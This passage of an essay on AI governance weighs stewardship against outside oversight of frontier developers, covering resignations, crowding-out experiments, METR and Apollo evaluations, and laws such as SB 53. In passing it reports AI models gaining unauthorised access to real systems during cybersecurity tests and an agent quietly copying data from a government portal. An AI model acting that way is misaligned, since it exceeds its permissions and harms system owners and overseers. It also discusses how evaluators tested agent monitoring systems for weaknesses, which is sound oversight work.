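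Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was speaking for himself, not for the company. His statement carries more weight than a similar one from someone who has left, since he still has a job and colleagues to lose. His freedom to say this openly also suggests that Anthropic tolerates dissent better than OpenAI did when it was using its exit agreements.

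David Robinson knew OpenAI's safety work from the inside, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He warned that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That doesn't answer his point, because a company can keep improving its safeguards and still discover each problem too late.

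Both men offered informed judgements about whether the companies were careful enough, and other informed people disagree. Unlike Piper in 2024, they did not expose a particular hidden act. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure, but the dismissals, even if justified, could make remaining staff more cautious about speaking to outsiders.

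On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. When staff follow his advice, the company loses their skills and the reassurance their presence gives the public. But it also loses some of the people most likely to object to a reckless decision or to tell the public about it later. The case for leaving is therefore strongest for people whose employer already ignores their objections.

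### What outsiders don't hear about

Scandals are a biased sample of how companies behave. If an engineer stops a dangerous test, there is no victim, lawsuit or news story, so the public rarely hears about it. People who resign in protest are not typical employees either, and a company with thousands of staff would probably have a few such resignations even if it were well run.

Openness can also make a company look worse than its rivals. Suppose one developer has 20 serious incidents in a year, detects 18 and publishes them all. Another has 40, detects 10 and publishes 2. Anyone who counts published incidents will think the second developer is nine times safer, although it had twice as many incidents. OpenAI's 19 cases came from a review of billions of test and training runs, and a company that searched less thoroughly would have found fewer. If journalists and governments punish disclosure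 more than silence, developers will learn to search less thoroughly and publish less.

Other biases make companies look better than they are. Employees with valuable shares have a reason to keep quiet even without a threatening contract, and a company decides which of its failures to publish. The lack of a comparable scandal at Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence that it behaves better. This is especially true because METR, after seeing examples withheld from the public, came to suspect that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

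## Does outside oversight undermine stewardship or support it?

More outside oversight would expose more of developers' mistakes, but stewardship theorists would worry about it crowding out people's own motivation. People who already care about safety may take close supervision as a sign of distrust and start doing only what the rules require.

### How control can weaken motivation

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this idea with a game in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, started with 120 points, and the other, the principal, started with none. Each point the agent gave to the principal was doubled. Before the agent decided how much to give, the principal could impose a minimum contribution or leave the agent free. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed the minimum.

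| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given by free agents | Average given by controlled agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The two lower minimums reduced how much agents gave overall, while the highest increased giving by more than the loss of goodwill reduced it. Most of the agents who gave less when a minimum was imposed said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

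Other economists who repeated the experiment mostly found smaller hidden costs. In an extension with 228 people who earned a flat fee regardless of how they played, the hidden costs outweighed the benefits of control. Resentment of control may therefore matter most when little money is at stake, which is not the case at a frontier developer.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), the best-known field study of crowding out, followed ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting apparently came to see lateness as something they could pay for.

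The form of control also matters. In a related experiment, *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* found smaller hidden costs when a restriction applied to all agents in advance than when a principal imposed it on one agent. By that logic, a law covering every large developer should offend a steward less than a rule aimed at one company. The experiments restricted what people could do, whereas outside evaluators mostly observe and report, so the results may overstate the damage evaluators do.

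### Combining trust with verification

Sundaramurthy and Lewis argued in 2003 that boards need both control and collaboration. When directors only control, managers become defensive, which seems to justify even more control. Groupthink can develop if directors only collaborate, especially after a run of good results. They recommend trusting people's motives while encouraging argument about their decisions, as an airline does when it trusts a captain but still has a second pilot check the instruments.

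Researchers in public administration have tried to combine the two theories in a similar way. Salomonsen, Schillemans and Brummel (2024), in *Aligning the steering of governmental organizations*, compared the supervision that Danish public bodies received with the supervision they wanted. The match was closer at government agencies than at educational institutions, mostly because people at the agencies had closer contact with their supervisors and felt they were in a real partnership. This suggests that supervision and trust can coexist. But the study measured whether supervision matched what the organisations wanted, and they may want a supervisor who asks too little of them.

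### How sure must the principal be?

The earlier calculation of when trust is worthwhile did not separate the cost of monitoring from the harm it can do to a steward's work, but this illustrative version does. As before, *p* is the probability that the manager is a steward. *L* is now the whole loss if the principal trusts a self-interested manager, *c* is the cost of monitoring, and *h* is the harm to a steward's work. Suppose at first that monitoring prevents the whole loss.

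A principal who trusts the manager expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L*. A principal who monitors expects to lose *c* + *ph*, because monitoring always costs *c* and also does harm *h* if the manager is a steward. Trust is better when the first amount is smaller, that is, when

*p* > (*L* − *c*) / (*L* + *h*)

With *c* = 5, *h* = 10 and a possible loss of 100, the principal should rely on trust only if the manager is more than 86% likely to be a steward. If the possible loss is 10,000, the threshold rises to 99.85%, and few people could be that sure of a close colleague, let alone a company.

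Monitoring rarely works perfectly. If it prevents only some of the loss, the preventable part replaces *L* in the formula.

| Share of the loss that monitoring prevents | Threshold if *L* = 100 | Threshold if *L* = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 86% | 99.85% |
| Half | 75% | 99.7% |
| One-tenth | 25% | 98.5% |

Weak monitoring is often not worth its cost when the stakes are small. It nearly always is when they are very large, but it may still leave far too much risk. If the manager is 90% likely to be a steward and *L* is 10,000, the average cost is 1,000 with trust and 514 with monitoring that prevents half the loss.

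A stewardship theorist could reply that *h* should rise with the stakes. Suppose monitoring makes stewards careless enough to add a 5% chance of losing everything. With *L* at 10,000, *h* is then 500 instead of 10, and the threshold for monitoring that prevents half the loss falls to about 91%. Raising the stakes further barely changes that threshold. The argument therefore depends on both the size of a possible catastrophe and whether outside oversight makes careful people less careful about catastrophes.

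### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has asked the nonprofit evaluator METR to review several of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, a reassurance that will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

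Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. However, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they could question the report's reasoning but not look for evidence it had left out.

Two other reviews followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reviewer that wanted only to please the company would probably not have published these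 criticisms. Still, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion all three times, so nobody has seen what would happen if METR rejected it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators used to test mainly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. To catch such problems, outsiders need to see how a company trains its models and uses them internally.

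In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff are getting company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each working within an agreed scope.

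| Assessment | What the assessors can see | Who controls publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff can see | Anthropic has no veto and can redact only narrow categories, such as customer data |
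| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use of models, within limits, for four months | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal tests of models' alignment, for six weeks | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The November assessment shows how much a right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since helping them could intensify the race that worries safety researchers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. But readers who cannot check Anthropic's claims have to trust METR's judgement instead.

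OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that they did not have employee-level access. Other safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research had six people at OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. It had also insisted on being free to describe the limits of its work publicly, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

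Apollo soon used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion. If Apollo had not been free to say so, people might have taken an inconclusive result to mean that the pilot had found no problems.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to remove. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's standard of independence excludes evaluators who own its shares or depend on it for money, but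 does not cover social ties.

METR's size may be the easiest of these problems to solve, since it secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its lack of authority is harder to fix. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell the public but couldn't stop the company. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, though doing so after a critical report would damage its reputation.

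### What laws and the White House accord add

Laws are harder for a company to withdraw from than voluntary evaluations. They also cover competitors, which reduces the commercial cost of being careful. Four sets of rules now matter most to frontier developers:

| Rules | Some of the main duties | Consequences of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
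| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Fines of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks, in many cases with independent evaluators. Report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. | Companies choose whether to sign, but the law behind the code allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
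| The White House accord of September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors | The commitments are voluntary |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If such a fine affects motivation at all, it could do what the small penalty did at the day-care centres, where parents began to treat a duty as something they could pay to skip. A fine of 3% of turnover would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate, which no company would treat as a routine expense.

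SB 53 also protects whistleblowers among the staff who manage a developer's most serious risks. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These rules meet part of what the right-to-warn signatories asked for in 2024, but they leave out many employees and don't protect people who take confidential information to the press. New York's legislators dropped a similar section from the RAISE Act, so staff there depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

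SB 53's definition of a reportable incident leaves another gap. It mainly covers death, injury and a greater risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI might not have had to report an agent that quietly copied data from an Australian government portal. Such incidents can be early signs of worse ones, as happened in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

Six companies joined the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they had agreed to set up their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. SpaceX's participation could be important because xAI has had little outside scrutiny. xAI was not among the four developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot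 assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies.

The accord allows very different kinds of audit. OpenAI says its limited pilot fulfils the accord, according to Mowshowitz, so a company could meet the December deadline without letting its auditors see much.

### Do developers support the rules they ask for?

A company that serves humanity should welcome rules that make it safer, even if they cost it money. Altman appeared to do so in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. The following month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In August 2024, OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that came before SB 53, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. This is consistent with wanting a federal licence, but it left OpenAI free of both state and federal rules of this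 kind in the meantime.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, according to Forkast. Its president, Greg Brockman, has meanwhile helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is evidence of his views rather than company policy.

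The other developers' records on oversight don't neatly match their legal structures. Musk supported SB 1047, although it would have applied to xAI. Google and Meta objected to it. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Anthropic has the strongest record of supporting regulation. It wrote in 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the costs, and it endorsed SB 53 the following year. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Amodei says that the company took a political risk by arguing for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

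Anthropic's support for SB 53 is only moderately strong evidence of stewardship, because Anthropic already did much of what the law requires and its rivals would have to do the same. A better test is whether a developer supports rules that would let someone else stop it. The confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 counts against the company on that test. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it proved in court that a catastrophe was imminent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no federal law.

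Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. Amodei also accepted that the company could have handled the bill better, and he cited sacrifices it had made elsewhere for safety. Careless drafting could explain the wording, but a confidential draft is better evidence of what a company wants than a public endorsement.

### Has oversight made developers less careful?

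No study appears to have measured whether developers take less care when outsiders are watching, so the evidence comes from individual cases. One of them strongly suggests the opposite. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it.

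Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The staff might have discovered the gap anyway, but preparing for outsiders led them to check their own work more thoroughly, whereas crowding out would predict less thorough checking.

Outsiders have also found weaknesses that insiders had missed. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a member of METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities within three weeks. Both companies had allowed these tests, as a steward would be expected to.

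The best evidence that outside oversight crowds out stewardship concerns what companies promise, not how much care they take. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic has written a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised it as weaker and said it contained nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also dropped its unconditional promise to pause, though it blamed competition and too little regulation.

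Weaker promises give outsiders less to hold Anthropic to, though they do not prove that its staff became less careful. If companies react to a legal minimum as Falk and Kosfeld's agents did, lenient standards that careful developers already exceed carry the greatest risk of crowding out voluntary effort.
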